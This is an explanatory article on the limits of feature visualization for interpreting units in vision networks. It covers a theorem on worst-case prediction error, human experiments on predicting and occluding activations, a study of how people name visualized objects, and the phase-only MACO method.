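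A reader who says "fur" after seeing the images is right about both units, but the images don't show how much fur it takes to activate either one. They are equally probable for A and B, so a reader who already favored B and became more confident after seeing them would make the same error as the people who drew colored beads.

Geirhos and colleagues prove a general version of this. Take any rule for turning the two images and their activations into predictions, and any function that the unit might compute. There is always another function with the same two images and activations for which the rule's largest error is at least

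(maximum activation − minimum activation) / 2

A person who ignores the feature visualizations and always predicts the activation halfway between the maximum and the minimum can never be wrong by more than half the range. The proof shows that seeing the visualizations does not reduce this worst-case error. But it concerns the largest error over every possible picture, including ones nobody would ever take, so a prediction rule with a large error on one strange picture may still work well on most photographs.

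### Which assumptions make prediction possible

A reader who already knows something about the unit might do better. Geirhos and colleagues considered ten levels of prior knowledge, from none to certainty that the activation never changes. In this table, "no" means the images cannot guarantee a correct answer.

| What the reader knows about the unit | Can they predict its activation, exactly or approximately? | Can they tell if it is nearer the maximum or the minimum? |
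|---|---|---|
| Nothing (a black box) | No | No |
| It is part of a neural network | No | No |
| The network has been trained to minimize its errors | No | No |
| Its activation changes no faster than a known limit | No | Only if the limit is low |
| Its graph consists of straight pieces | No | No |
| It only ever rises, or only ever falls, as its inputs increase | No | No |
| Its graph is convex, meaning that it never bulges upward | No | No |
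| It is affine (a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant), with several inputs | No | No |
| It is affine, with one input | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

Units A and B already cover several rows because both have graphs made of straight pieces, both only rise, and a neural network can compute either one exactly. The row on trained networks is easy to overinterpret because Geirhos and colleagues prove that row's result by constructing data for which the troublesome function is the best possible answer. They do not show that training on ImageNet produces such functions.

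A limit on how fast the activation can change helps only if it is strict. Suppose the activation depends on one input and has its minimum, 0, at input 0 and its maximum, 1, at input 1. If the activation can change no faster than the input, it must rise in a straight line, and the reader can predict every value. If it can change twice as fast, it could behave like either A or B.

Knowing that the unit was convex would help a reader a little, because the reader could rule out B, whose graph, unlike A's, is not convex. Even then, Geirhos and colleagues show that the largest error can be a quarter of the range.

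Affine units are about as simple as units get, and they show how an unimportant element can mislead a careful reader. Imagine a picture with only two pixels, each with a brightness from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and two units that compute

C = 0.99 × left + 0.01 × (1 − right)

D = 0.01 × left + 0.99 × (1 − right)

Unit C depends almost entirely on the left pixel and unit D on the right one. But both reach their maximum when the left pixel is white and the right pixel is black, and both reach their minimum when the colors are reversed. The reader therefore cannot tell from the maximum and minimum images which pixel matters to each unit. When both pixels are white, C's activation is 0.99 and D's is 0.01.

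Geirhos and colleagues point out that a penalty can help here. Suppose the program also subtracts the squared distance of each pixel from medium gray, 0.5. The best image for C then has a left pixel of 0.995 and a right pixel of 0.495, so only the left one stands out. The best image for D has a left pixel of 0.505 and a right pixel of 0.005. Although the penalties described earlier can distort an image, this one makes the important pixel visible. It works because the units are affine, which a whole convolutional network generally is not.

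The graph of an affine unit with one input is a straight line, so the two known points determine it completely. A constant unit has the same activation for every picture. These are the only rows where the images guarantee a correct prediction, and their units are far simpler than the ones people usually want to interpret.

### From possible functions to trained networks and people

In a poster, Geirhos and colleagues describe feature visualizations as "provably unable to reliably predict even simple function behavior". Their theorem does not show that the images never help, although the wording is easy to read that way. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the result more carefully, as a proof that feature visualizations cannot guarantee an understanding of the model.

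The theorem does not establish how often trained networks contain units that mislead a reader. Geirhos and colleagues say their counterexamples are simple functions that a network could easily learn, but they don't know how likely networks are to learn them. Finding out would require a much better theory of which functions training produces. The theorem would still be true if nearly all the fur units in real networks behaved like B, in which case a reader who always assumed B would usually be right.

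This also explains why the theorem is consistent with Borowski and colleagues' finding that people who see feature visualizations can predict a unit's preferences better than chance. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that people's assumptions may happen to fit the units in the experiment but would fail for other possible functions. The experiment's task was also easier than the one in the theorem, because participants chose between photographs with extremely high and extremely low activations. A person choosing between a picture with no fur and one full of fur would be right about both A and B.

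Geirhos and colleagues tried to connect the theory to human readers by testing whether people do better with units that behave more linearly, which should hold if simple functions are easier to interpret. For 84 units with scores from an earlier human experiment, they started from highly activating photographs, ran the optimization, and measured how sharply the gradient turned from one step to the next. In what they call preliminary evidence, units whose gradients turned less at the very beginning tended to have better human scores. The correlation between turning and score was −0.36, which accounts for only about 13 percent of the variation in the rankings. It weakened when they included all 512 steps, and a second measure of linearity showed no relationship with the scores.

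The theorem gives no reason to prefer natural exemplars either. Photographs pass the sanity check almost by definition, but two units can share their five or ten most activating photographs and still respond differently to others. In the fur example, photographs with moderate activations would be more informative, because a picture that is half fur distinguishes A from B.

### Exploration and confirmation

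Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualizations for exploration, not confirmation. A researcher can hypothesize from an image full of fur that the unit detects fur, but shouldn't then cite the same image as proof. They also recommend combining the images with other methods, including natural exemplars, and running the sanity check on every new visualization method.

To confirm the hypothesis, the researcher needs tests that could prove it wrong, like the spoon in the dog detector example. Such tests can expose a wrong label, but testing a claim about how much fur the unit needs requires more pictures, with different amounts of fur.

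*Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) draws a similarly cautious conclusion about a model that predicts brain activity. The researchers optimized an image to raise the model's predicted response in a brain area known to respond to faces. The image raised it about four times as much as a photograph of a face did, but the paper says this does not mean that the model treats the image as a face in any everyday sense. Neuroscientists already knew what the brain area responds to, so the researchers could compare the image with an independent answer, which does not exist for most units inside a vision network.

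## Laboratory experiments on what readers recognize and predict

The theorem in the previous section covers any function a unit might compute, so it doesn't show how much feature visualizations help people with the units that training produces. Borowski and colleagues measured this in two laboratory experiments, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2021. As far as they knew, earlier studies had tested only whether explanations help people predict a network's final decision, not the activation of a unit in the middle of the network. Their participants had to predict which photographs activate a unit. In a 2020 study by another group, participants had to name what feature visualizations showed, and they found this much harder.

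### The prediction task

Each trial concerned one unit. The right side of the screen showed nine reference images that activated the unit very strongly, and the left side showed nine with extremely low activations. Two new photographs, the query images, appeared in the center, and the participant used the reference images to pick the one that also activated the unit strongly. Guessing would be right half the time. Participants had no time limit. They rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 3 and then saw which photograph was correct.

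Ten people familiar with convolutional networks took part in the first experiment. Each judged 45 units of Inception-V1 under three conditions, with feature visualizations, natural exemplars, or no images as references. Borowski and colleagues made the feature visualizations with the method of Olah and colleagues, including the diversity term that forces images to differ. When a unit came up again in another condition, the participant saw new query images, so they could not rely on remembering the earlier answer.

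The researchers made the task easy because they wanted to know how much feature visualizations could help at best. They drew the query images from 50,000 photographs. The correct image was always among the 110 that activated the unit most, and the wrong one was among the 20 that activated it least. The results are therefore closer to an upper limit than to an estimate of how well people would do with ordinary photographs, most of which activate the unit less strongly than the first group and more strongly than the second.

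In a few trials, one query image was a copy of a reference image, so anyone paying attention would get the answer right. Participants got only 2 of 180 such trials wrong in the first experiment and 13 of 736 in the second, so carelessness explains few of their errors.

### Accuracy with feature visualizations and photographs

In the first experiment, participants chose correctly 82 percent of the time with feature visualizations and 92 percent of the time with natural exemplars. Without reference images, they did little better than chance. Borowski and colleagues had included the natural exemplars as a simple baseline and did not expect them to be more helpful than the feature visualizations.

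To see what these percentages mean, suppose that a participant either knows the answer or guesses. If k is the share of answers she knows, then

accuracy = k + (1 − k) / 2

If people either know the answer or guess between two options, an accuracy of 82 percent corresponds to knowing 64 percent of the answers, and 92 percent corresponds to knowing 84 percent. This model is crude, because people also have hunches that are better than guesses, but it shows that 82 percent is further from complete understanding than it sounds.

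The second experiment had 23 participants, 10 of them experts, and used 80 units from five layers. It also varied how many reference images people saw. The table shows the accuracies that the paper gives as numbers.

| Reference images | Feature visualizations | Natural exemplars |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment: nine with high and nine with low activations | 82% | 92% |
| Second experiment: nine with high and nine with low activations | 72% | 91% |
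| Second experiment: one with high activation | 64% | 73% |

Participants scored about the same with natural exemplars in both experiments, but ten points lower with feature visualizations in the second, and it is not clear why. The first experiment included nine units that the researchers had picked because their images looked easy to interpret, but these units cannot explain the whole drop. Even if participants had answered correctly for all nine, they would still have scored 77.5 percent on the other 36. The second experiment also tested different people and mostly different units. The ranking of the two kinds of image is therefore more trustworthy than any single score for feature visualizations.

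Borowski and colleagues raise the objection that photographs had an unfair advantage, because the query images were also photographs with extreme activations. They reply that people mainly want to know how units behave on natural images, and that feature visualizations ought to help with that.

This is a good reply if the aim is to predict activations, but less so if it is to find their cause. If a unit responds to grass and the photographs all show cows on grass, a participant who matches the cows gets the answer right for the wrong reason. Synthetic images are meant to leave out the cows, but this is an advantage in the task only if a trial compares a cow without grass to grass without a cow. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) came closer to such a test in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, by covering different parts of the same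 photograph.

### One image or many

Many publications show a single feature visualization for each unit. Participants who saw only one visualization were right 64 percent of the time (the paper's abstract gives 65). If they knew the answer in some trials and guessed in the rest, with a 50 percent chance of guessing correctly, they knew it in only 28 percent of the trials.

Accuracy rose when participants saw nine strongly activating images instead of one, and when they also saw images with low activations. Going from one image to the full set of 18 raised accuracy by 18 points with photographs and by 8 with feature visualizations. This may be because nine photographs usually differ in many ways, so whatever they share stands out. Nine images from the same optimization procedure share its artifacts as well as what the unit responds to, even when a diversity term makes them more varied.

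Some participants said that if they could tell which query image belonged with the low-activation images, they chose the other one. For example, if the low-activation images all show vertical stripes and one query image is a picket fence, a participant can reject the fence and answer correctly without knowing what activates the unit. Three participants stressed how important the low-activation images were to their decisions, so some of the correct answers were probably reached by elimination.

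Images with low activations can also confuse people. For one unit, the feature visualizations for both very low and very high activations contained eyes. The low-activation visualizations also had shapes like limbs, and the high-activation ones had earthy colors. One participant's correct query image was a frog, which could match either set. The other participants saw different photographs for this unit, and eight of the ten participants answered correctly.

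### Experts and hand-picked units

Borowski and colleagues found no significant difference in performance between experts and lay people, though they had expected one. They gave the lay participants a simpler explanation, describing the images as the "favorite images" of a computer program. The experiment had only 10 experts and 13 lay people, so it could have missed a modest difference. When the researchers grouped the experts by how well they knew feature visualizations, accuracy with the synthetic images fell with experience in the first experiment and rose with it in the second, but some subgroups contained only one person.

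This does not show whether expertise makes people more or less prone to confirmation bias. The experts may have had general expectations about what networks detect, but they had no earlier opinion about these particular units and no published claim to defend.

The nine hand-picked units addressed another worry, that researchers publish only their clearest images. Seven came from a selection that Olah and colleagues had published, and Borowski and colleagues chose the other two. Participants did slightly better with these units than with randomly chosen ones. The difference was significant when the researchers analyzed feature visualizations and natural exemplars together (p = 0.035), but not when they analyzed either alone. There may be a small effect, but nine units are too few to measure it well. Natural exemplars helped participants more than feature visualizations did, even for these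 units, whose visualizations researchers had picked as clear.

### Confidence, speed and repeated trials

When participants answered correctly, they gave the highest confidence rating much more often with natural exemplars than with feature visualizations, and they answered about 3.7 seconds faster on average. Part of the difference in confidence is expected because correct answers include lucky guesses. In the model above, guesses make up 22 percent of correct answers at 82 percent accuracy, but only 9 percent at 92 percent accuracy.

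Confidence in wrong answers would be more informative about misreading. A participant who answers wrongly with a confidence rating of 3 seems to have a definite but mistaken idea of what the unit responds to, while one who gives a rating of 1 has probably recognized nothing useful. Borowski and colleagues plot the ratings for wrong answers in an appendix but discuss only those for correct answers in the text. Even many confident errors would not establish confirmation bias, because people can be confidently wrong about an image they had no expectations about.

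At the end of the first experiment, participants repeated six trials from each condition, three in which they had been most confident and three in which they had been least confident. With both kinds of reference image, they mostly gave the same answers again. Accuracy with feature visualizations fell slightly, although participants had already seen the correct answers and many said they remembered the trials. This is only weak evidence that people cling to a first interpretation, because there were just 60 repeated trials with feature visualizations, and participants may have remembered the pictures but forgotten which one was correct.

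### Easy and hard units

Borowski and colleagues also looked at each unit separately, though with only ten answers per unit in each condition. All ten participants were right about the easiest units with either kind of reference image. These units seemed to distinguish clear object parts (dogs from humans, or food from cats) or simple shapes (round from angular). Units in early layers were not easier with feature visualizations, although the researchers had expected them to be because they respond to simple things like stripes and colors. One early unit seemed to distinguish horizontal from vertical stripes, which was obvious from the photographs but surprisingly unclear in the synthetic images.

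For the unit that people found hardest with feature visualizations, they gave only four correct answers out of ten, compared with nine out of ten with natural exemplars. For another unit, they gave nine correct answers with feature visualizations and only four with natural exemplars. The average advantage of natural exemplars therefore does not hold for every unit, and someone who looks at both kinds of image may notice what one of them fails to show.

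After seeing the results, the researchers had the impression that units were hard when the reference images were very diverse or shared nothing that people have a concept for, when a query image resembled both the high and the low group, or when the decisive part was as small as an eye. They were also often surprised when participants identified the correct image, and could not tell how the participants had done it.

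If a feature visualization gave everyone the same false idea, and that idea favored the wrong photograph, hardly anyone would choose correctly. No unit's score was nearly that low. Ten people guessing at random would get four or fewer answers right about 38 percent of the time, so even the worst scores look more like confusion than a shared mistake. But the query images were so different from each other that many false ideas would still have led people to the right photograph.

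### How participants described the images

After the experiments, the researchers interviewed the experts from the first and the lay people from the second. The interviewees mentioned many different cues, including colors, edges, orientations, repeated patterns, small local structures and small objects. Most had changed their strategy during the experiment, and lay participants in particular said that the feedback after each trial had helped them learn new strategies.

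Repeated patterns may help with this kind of task because they are hard to overlook. If a feature visualization is full of copies of an eye, a participant may do well by choosing the photograph that contains an eye, whether she thinks it takes one eye or fifty to activate the unit. Being wrong about the number could mislead her only if she had to choose between a portrait and a photograph of a crowd, which this experiment was not designed to test.

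Participants also rated how intuitive they found the feature visualizations as an explanation of strongly activating photographs, on a scale from −100 to +100. The three units they rated all came from a selection of especially interpretable ones, yet the average ratings were close to neutral, and individual ratings varied widely. In the second experiment, participants rated the same units again at the end, and the average improved significantly for only one of the three.

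Interviewees were similarly divided. Some images made sense to them, others matched no concept they knew, and a few interviewees found the synthetic images exhausting to interpret. Four said their first gut feeling had been more reliable than further thought. This is relevant to confirmation bias because someone who trusts a first impression has less reason to look for evidence against it. However, these are self-reports, and the paper reports no comparison of first impressions with considered answers.

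### Correct predictions from wrong descriptions

On their project page, Borowski and colleagues describe the task as deciding which photograph in the center is more similar to the images on the right. People can judge similarity without being able to state what a unit responds to, and they can judge it well even while holding a false belief about the unit.

A participant who thinks the fur unit detects dogs will choose a photograph of a sheepdog over one of an empty sky and be told she is right. As in Wason's 2-4-6 task, the feedback seems to confirm a description that is too narrow. In the experiment, each trial in a block tested a different unit, so participants had little chance to build false confidence about any one of them. But a researcher who checked his description of a unit with a series of such obvious choices could easily fool himself.

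A better trial would use images for which the competing descriptions lead to different choices. Given a hairless dog and a fur coat, someone who thought "fur" would choose correctly, while someone who thought "dog" would not. Borowski and colleagues planned in later work to use query images with more similar activations. That would make the task harder but would not necessarily separate two descriptions, because a sheepdog and a poodle may differ slightly in activation while fitting both.

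In *Feature Visualizations do not sufficiently explain hidden units of Artificial Neural Networks*, Wichmann, Brendel and Klein (2023) made the task harder in another way. Their participants had to match five sets of exemplars with five others instead of choosing between two photographs. Random matching would get one pair right on average, or 20 percent, which leaves less room for lucky guesses. The researchers concluded that feature visualizations do not explain the units well enough.

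The experiments by Borowski and colleagues are good evidence of how often people mispredict a unit's response, but not of confirmation bias. The experimenters didn't record what participants believed about a unit beforehand or give different participants different expectations. Participants also saw the reference and query images together, so unlike a researcher who studies a unit for weeks, they had little time to settle on one idea before seeing anything that contradicted it.

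The experiment would have been more informative if participants had written down what they thought the unit responded to before seeing the query images. The researchers could then have checked whether wrong answers followed from wrong descriptions. In her dissertation, *Toward Understanding Visual Perception in Machines with Human Psychophysics*, Borowski (2022) concludes that people can learn something about a network from feature visualizations, but that natural images are sometimes more useful. She also stresses that researchers' claims have to match their experiments.

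### Naming what the images show

In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) aimed mainly to compare measures of how selectively a unit responds to one kind of object, because these measures often disagree. For one measure, they asked people what they saw in the unit's feature visualizations, to test whether they could recognize an object.

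Gale and colleagues used a learned image generator to make 100 feature visualizations for each unit they studied in AlexNet, an older convolutional network trained on ImageNet. They arranged each unit's 100 images in a single panel, making 3,299 panels in total. Five or six people judged each panel, saying whether the images had an object or concept in common and, if so, naming it. Unlike participants in a forced-choice experiment, they could say they saw nothing in common, so the researchers did not have to count guesses as recognition.

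| Part of AlexNet | "Yes" answers | Units for which at least 80% of viewers said "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Last convolutional layer | 22% | 4% |
| First fully connected layer | 21% | 3% |
| Output layer (one unit per category) | 71% | 59% |

People usually recognized something in the images for output units, which stand for categories such as a breed of dog, but they rarely agreed that there was an object in the images for units inside the network. Borowski and colleagues also tested units inside a network and found accuracies of 72 and 82 percent. These results are compatible because someone can match colors and textures without being able to name an object, and a unit that responds to diagonal stripes has no object to name. The studies also used different networks and ways of making the images, so their figures are not directly comparable.

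The low percentages are evidence against one version of the worry about bias, that people readily see objects in any feature visualization. If they did, they would have said "yes" far more often, especially as the question invited them to look for an object. But the two columns of the table also show that some people saw an object where others who looked at the same 100 images saw none. In the last convolutional layer, the units with at least 80 percent agreement can account for only about 4 of the 22 percentage points, so at least four fifths of the "yes" answers concerned panels on which viewers were more divided. The viewers' expectations may have differed, but so may their eyesight, patience, or idea of what counts as an object in common.

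Agreement among readers does not guarantee that a description is right either. For one unit in the last convolutional layer, everyone who saw the panel said that the images had an object in common, and the label was "dogs". The photograph that activated this unit most showed a dog, a flat-coated retriever, but the category with the highest average activation was the monarch butterfly. A reader who checked only the top photograph would have thought the label was correct.

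Gale and colleagues found the same problem with other measures of selectivity. Even the most selective units inside the network were poor detectors of their supposed object, because they responded weakly to many pictures of it or strongly to many pictures of other things. People who agree on a name for a feature visualization may describe the image correctly but still be wrong about what the unit responds to.

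The experiment did not vary what participants expected to see, but it would be easy to adapt. The materials are public on Gorilla, a platform for online experiments, under the title *Human interpretation of activation maximization images*. Other researchers could show the panels to two groups, telling only one beforehand that the unit probably detects dogs, and compare how many people in each group report seeing a dog.

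## Experiments on which part of an image matters

In Borowski and colleagues' task, a participant could answer correctly by matching one cow to another, even if the unit responded to grass. To test whether people can tell which part of an image matters, an experimenter has to change one part and leave the rest alone. Zimmermann and colleagues did this in 2021 by covering part of a photograph with a square and asking people to predict the effect. Comments on the earlier experiments from Chris Olah and others prompted the study.

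### The claim that synthetic images show causes

The study tests the argument from *Feature Visualization* that optimized images leave out things that merely accompany the cause of a unit's response. *Feature Visualization* gives three examples from one layer, where the photographs that activate the units suggest baseballs, animal faces and clouds, while the optimized images suggest stripes, snouts and fluffiness.

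Olah and colleagues add that tighter constraints make an image more realistic but may reintroduce misleading correlations. The argument therefore applies better to noisy images that people can hardly read than to the clearer ones publications usually show.

Zimmermann and colleagues reason that someone who understands what activates a unit can predict how changing an image will affect its activation. Someone who has learned from synthetic images that a unit responds to snouts should expect its activation to fall more when a square covers the snout than when it covers the ears. Someone who has seen only photographs of whole animal faces should be less sure which change would lower the activation more.

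### The task

Each trial started from a photograph that activated the unit very strongly. The participant saw this photograph and two copies of it, each with a square covering a different part, and chose the copy they thought activated the unit more. Most participants also saw nine reference images as evidence of what the unit responded to.

The squares were 90 pixels wide, or 40 percent of the photograph's width, so each covered 16 percent of its area. Each square was filled with the average color of the pixels it covered. For each photograph, a program found the position that left the activation highest and the one that left it lowest. In a hypothetical example, the activation for a photograph of a dog is 10. It falls to 9.5 when the square covers the lawn and to 3 when it covers the snout, so the correct answer is the copy with the lawn covered.

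The researchers tested 18 units of Inception-V1, two from each of nine layers, with ten different photographs per unit. They compared five conditions:

- **Synthetic:** nine feature visualizations, made with the method of Olah and colleagues and varied by the diversity term.
- **Natural:** nine natural exemplars.
- **Mixed:** five natural exemplars and four feature visualizations, a combination that researchers often use in practice.
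- **Blurred:** the photographs from the natural condition, out of focus except for one square, which the program placed where it kept the activation as high as possible.
- **None:** no reference images, so that participants had to judge from the photograph alone.

### Participants and exclusion rules

The study recruited 323 crowdworkers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The results cover the 250 who passed every quality check, 50 in each condition. Each worker saw only one condition and judged each unit once, without feedback. The instructions avoided technical terms and described the correct image as the one "more favored" by a machine.

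Zimmermann and colleagues set five exclusion rules before collecting the data. Workers had to answer a block of four practice trials perfectly within five attempts. They also had to get at least two of three obvious catch trials right, and they could not choose the same side every time. They had to spend at least 20 seconds on the instructions and between 90 seconds and 15 minutes on the whole experiment. Workers without reference images had shorter minimum times, and they did not need a perfect practice block because the practice trials had no obvious answer without references.

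The study's two lead authors, Zimmermann and Borowski, also took part as experts and completed all the trials in every condition. They understood the task and had good reason to try hard, so their scores give a rough upper limit for human performance. But they saw the same photographs repeatedly and had marked the main object in each one before starting, which may have influenced their choices.

### Accuracy in the five conditions

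| Reference images | Crowdworkers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 67% (68% in the abstract) | 69% |
| Natural | 67% | 73% |
| Mixed | 67% | 68% |
| Blurred | 66% | 70% |
| None | 60% | 62% |

People gave about 8 more correct answers per 100 trials with feature visualizations than with no reference images, or 7 more according to the figure in the paper's text. Accuracy without reference images differed significantly from accuracy in each of the other conditions. If people either know an answer or guess, the 68 percent accuracy with visualizations means they knew the answer in 36 percent of trials, and the 60 percent accuracy without reference images means they knew it in 20 percent.

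The study found no advantage for synthetic images over the alternatives, but it could have missed a small one. The reported margins of two standard errors are 4 points for synthetic images and 3 for natural ones. Combining them gives a margin of about 5 points for the difference, so the true difference could plausibly be a few points in either direction.

Carelessness probably does not explain the modest scores. The experts did only slightly better than the crowdworkers, and the crowdworkers spent about seven seconds on each trial with synthetic images, compared with about four seconds on each trial without references.

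The blurred condition removed most of the unimportant elements from each reference photograph and left one sharp square to mark the part that mattered, much as a transparency mask is supposed to do in a feature visualization. Yet people did no better than with ordinary photographs, and they took longer, about nine seconds per trial. Perhaps they could see where to look but not what the nine squares had in common, or perhaps the squares were hard to recognize without their surroundings.

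Seeing both kinds of image did not help either. Fel and colleagues later proposed showing feature visualizations beside crops from photographs to reduce confirmation bias. The mixed condition did not test for bias, but its results give no evidence that such a combination makes readers more accurate.

### The causal argument after the experiment

The synthetic images did not help people more than photographs did in this task, although they should have if they isolated causes in a form that people could use. The researchers conclude that the method gives people no better causal understanding than much simpler alternatives.

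A comparison with the earlier task suggests that the argument may be half right. To check that crowdworkers would give usable data, Zimmermann and colleagues repeated part of Borowski and colleagues' experiment with 260 of them. When the workers chose between two different photographs, they were right 84 percent of the time with natural exemplars and 65 percent with synthetic images. In the occlusion task, where both options came from the same photograph, the 19-point advantage of natural exemplars disappeared.

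Photographs may have helped in the earlier task partly because people could compare whole scenes, which doesn't help when both options show the same scene. This fits the view of Olah and colleagues that photographs mix what causes a unit to respond with what merely appears alongside it. But accuracy with synthetic images was about the same in both tasks, so there is no sign that these images supply the information photographs lack. The comparison is only suggestive, because the tasks also differed in difficulty and used partly different units.

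Olah and colleagues' argument is about what the images contain, whereas the experiment measured how people used them. An image might isolate a snout perfectly but look too strange for anyone to recognize the snout. The squares were also too large to test some of the distinctions that synthetic images are supposed to reveal. If a square hides a dog's whole face, someone who thinks the unit responds to faces will give the same answer as someone who knows it responds to snouts.

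### Simple rules that ignore the references

People without reference images still did better than chance, so the photographs alone must contain clues. Zimmermann and colleagues calculated how well someone would do by following a fixed rule without reference images.

| Rule for choosing a copy | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Keep the center of the photograph visible | 49% |
| Keep the main object visible | 63% |
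| Hide the area with the least variation, such as blue sky | 63% |
| Hide the area that people are least likely to look at | 61% |

A program could apply three of the rules. For the last of these, it used a saliency model, which predicts where people look in a picture. The object rule needed human judgment, so three of the researchers marked which square hid more of the main object. When they could not identify a main object, the analysis replaced their answer with a random choice between the two squares.

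The 63 percent for the object rule is the average of the three researchers' separate scores. A majority vote among them would have reached 70 percent, even though the vote was unclear in 58 of the 180 trials and had to be settled at random. If half of those random choices were right, the vote was correct in about 80 percent of the other 122 trials. Keeping the main object visible is therefore a very good strategy when a photograph has an obvious one. But because a majority vote evens out individual mistakes, it is fairer to compare the participants' scores with 63 percent than with 70.

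By that standard, crowdworkers with reference images did only about 4 points better than a rule that ignores those images. The images may have contributed more than that, because participants weren't told about the rule, and those without reference images did slightly worse than it. Still, someone who used trials like these to check a description of a unit could be right most of the time while learning almost nothing from the feature visualization.

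### A prior belief or a sensible guess

Readers can reasonably assume, before they see any evidence, that a unit responds to the main object. ImageNet's labels name objects, and a network that learns to predict those labels will probably develop many units that respond to parts of objects. Readers would show confirmation bias only if they gave too little weight to reference images that contradict this assumption.

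Overall accuracy cannot separate these cases. Imagine two readers who each answer 67 of 100 trials correctly, where the object rule gives the right answer in 63. An even-handed reader is right 67 percent of the time whether the rule works or not. A reader who leans heavily on the object might be right in 90 percent of the trials where the rule works and 28 percent of those where it fails, which also comes to 67 correct answers:

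0.90 × 63 + 0.28 × 37 ≈ 67

Telling the two readers apart requires scoring the two groups of trials separately. Zimmermann and colleagues could not do this for the object rule because too many photographs had no clear main object.

Even a lopsided score like the second reader's would not prove bias. The object rule is right in 63% of trials, so a reader who knows this starts with odds of about 1.7 to 1 in its favor. Suppose the reference images are 1.5 times as probable if the background matters than if the object does. The odds fall to about 1.1 to 1, and the reader should still choose the object. If the images are five times as probable, the odds fall to about 0.3 to 1, and the reader should choose the background. Someone who kept choosing the object in that case would be weighing the evidence badly. The study did not measure how strongly each set of reference images favored one answer,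 so we can't tell which choices were unreasonable.

The experiment may also have contributed to the belief. The worked example in the instructions used a photograph of a bird, a dog and water. The squares covered the bird and the dog, and the reference images showed bird-like shapes. Participants could easily have concluded that the task was to find the right object.

Participants scored clearly below chance on one unit in the second of the nine layers, which suggests that many of them shared a mistaken belief about what it detected and therefore chose the wrong copy. If a unit responds to background texture, for example, people who choose the copy that keeps the object visible will usually be wrong. The paper shows examples for a low-scoring unit in this layer, but neither the reference images nor the photographs make clear what it responds to. Participants never wrote down what they thought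 a unit detected, so this explanation for the below-chance score is a guess. For most units, scores were similar across the five conditions, so the unit mattered more than the type of reference image.

### How far readers agreed

Two groups can have the same accuracy and make completely different mistakes. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore compared participants trial by trial, using a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

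kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two people would agree on half of the trials by chance and actually agree on 65 percent, kappa is (0.65 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 0.3. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and a negative value means less.

| Reference images | Agreement between participants (kappa) | Agreement with the saliency rule (kappa) |
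|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 0.14 | 0.27 |
| Natural | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| Mixed | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Blurred | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| None | 0.28 | 0.32 |

People who saw only feature visualizations agreed with each other less than people who saw no reference images, although they were more often right. People without references all had the same photograph to go on and probably similar habits, such as looking for the main object. The synthetic images seem to have led people away from those habits in different ways. A kappa of 0.14 means that two people gave the same answer in roughly six trials out of ten, compared with five if they had guessed at random.

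The researchers suggest that people use the information in natural images more consistently because they are more familiar with them. The results fit this explanation. Participants who saw synthetic images agreed slightly more with those who saw natural exemplars (0.22) than with each other (0.14), which can happen when both groups follow roughly the same tendency but one follows it more erratically. In a simple model of this, the agreement between the groups would be the square root of the product of the agreement levels within each group (0.14 × 0.33), or about 0.21, close to the observed 0.22.

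Low agreement is evidence of a readability problem, but it could have two causes. Readers may have seen nothing definite and partly guessed, or each may have had a clear but different idea of what the image showed. Only readers with a clear idea could have been defending a belief. Repeating the trials with the same people could have distinguished the two causes, since guessers would have changed many of their answers and the others would have kept theirs, but the crowdworkers judged each unit only once.

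The results also count against a simple bias shared by everyone. If feature visualizations regularly led everyone to see the same familiar thing, such as a dog's face, people would have made the same mistakes and agreed with each other more. Biases that differ from person to person remain possible.

Participants' choices also matched the saliency rule's more often than accuracy alone can explain. If a person is right 67 percent of the time, the rule is right 61 percent of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated, they will agree on about 54 percent of trials. They actually agreed on roughly 65 percent with synthetic images and 70 percent with natural ones. People evidently tended to keep eye-catching areas visible, with or without reference images. They showed no such preference for the center of the photograph, and their agreement with a rule favoring the center was close to zero.

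### Square patches and a single network

A square of fixed size cannot follow the outline of a snout or hide a thin stripe without hiding much else. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that this limits how precisely the task can test causes. The two squares could also overlap, which made the copies more alike.

Repeated content also makes the task harder. The study averaged each unit's activation over all positions, so if a photograph shows twenty birds, a square that hides three of them may barely lower the average. The two copies then have similar activations, and even a reader who knows that the unit responds to birds may struggle to choose. Participants tended to score higher when the two activations were further apart. The rank correlation between this gap and accuracy was about 0.49 for units in the network's pooling branches, which made up half of the total, and weaker for the rest.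 Some wrong answers therefore reflect how close the two activations were rather than a misreading of the image.

Covering part of a photograph also adds a flat patch with four sharp edges, which a unit may respond to. The researchers checked whether the squares made the photographs too unusual for the network. For 97.8 percent of the images, the network's five most likely categories still overlapped with those for the uncovered photograph. This is reassuring about the network's final answers, but a unit in the middle of the network could react to the patch without changing them.

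The experiment also used only photographs from the 20 that activated each unit most, out of about 600,000, so it provides little evidence about how well people understand a unit's moderate responses. All 18 units belonged to Inception-V1, and the feature visualizations were made with a method from 2017. Each participant saw only one condition, so other researchers can add new kinds of image without repeating the original trials. Later studies have used the task to test newer visualization methods.

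## Experiments with newer visualization methods and more networks

The 2021 experiments tested a visualization method from 2017 on a single network, Inception-V1, so better images or newer networks might have given better results. Later experiments support this only in part. People are better at predicting what a network responds to when they see images made by MACO, a 2023 method that holds the strength of each frequency in an image constant, than when they see images made by the 2017 method. But when researchers compared the 2017 method with natural photographs in seven networks, the photographs helped people more in all seven.

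### Why MACO changes only the phase

For a single row of pixels, the sum of waves that MACO works with gives the brightness at position p:

brightness(p) = sum over all frequencies f of r(f) × cos(2πfp + φ(f))

Here r(f) is the magnitude and φ(f) is the phase of the wave with frequency f. A whole image is built the same way, from waves in every direction. An edge appears where many waves rise at the same place, so moving the waves moves the edges.

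Fel and colleagues optimized only the phases because, in the perception experiments they cite, people recognized objects mainly by phase. Fixing the magnitudes also halves the number of values to optimize and removes the need to choose a penalty weight.

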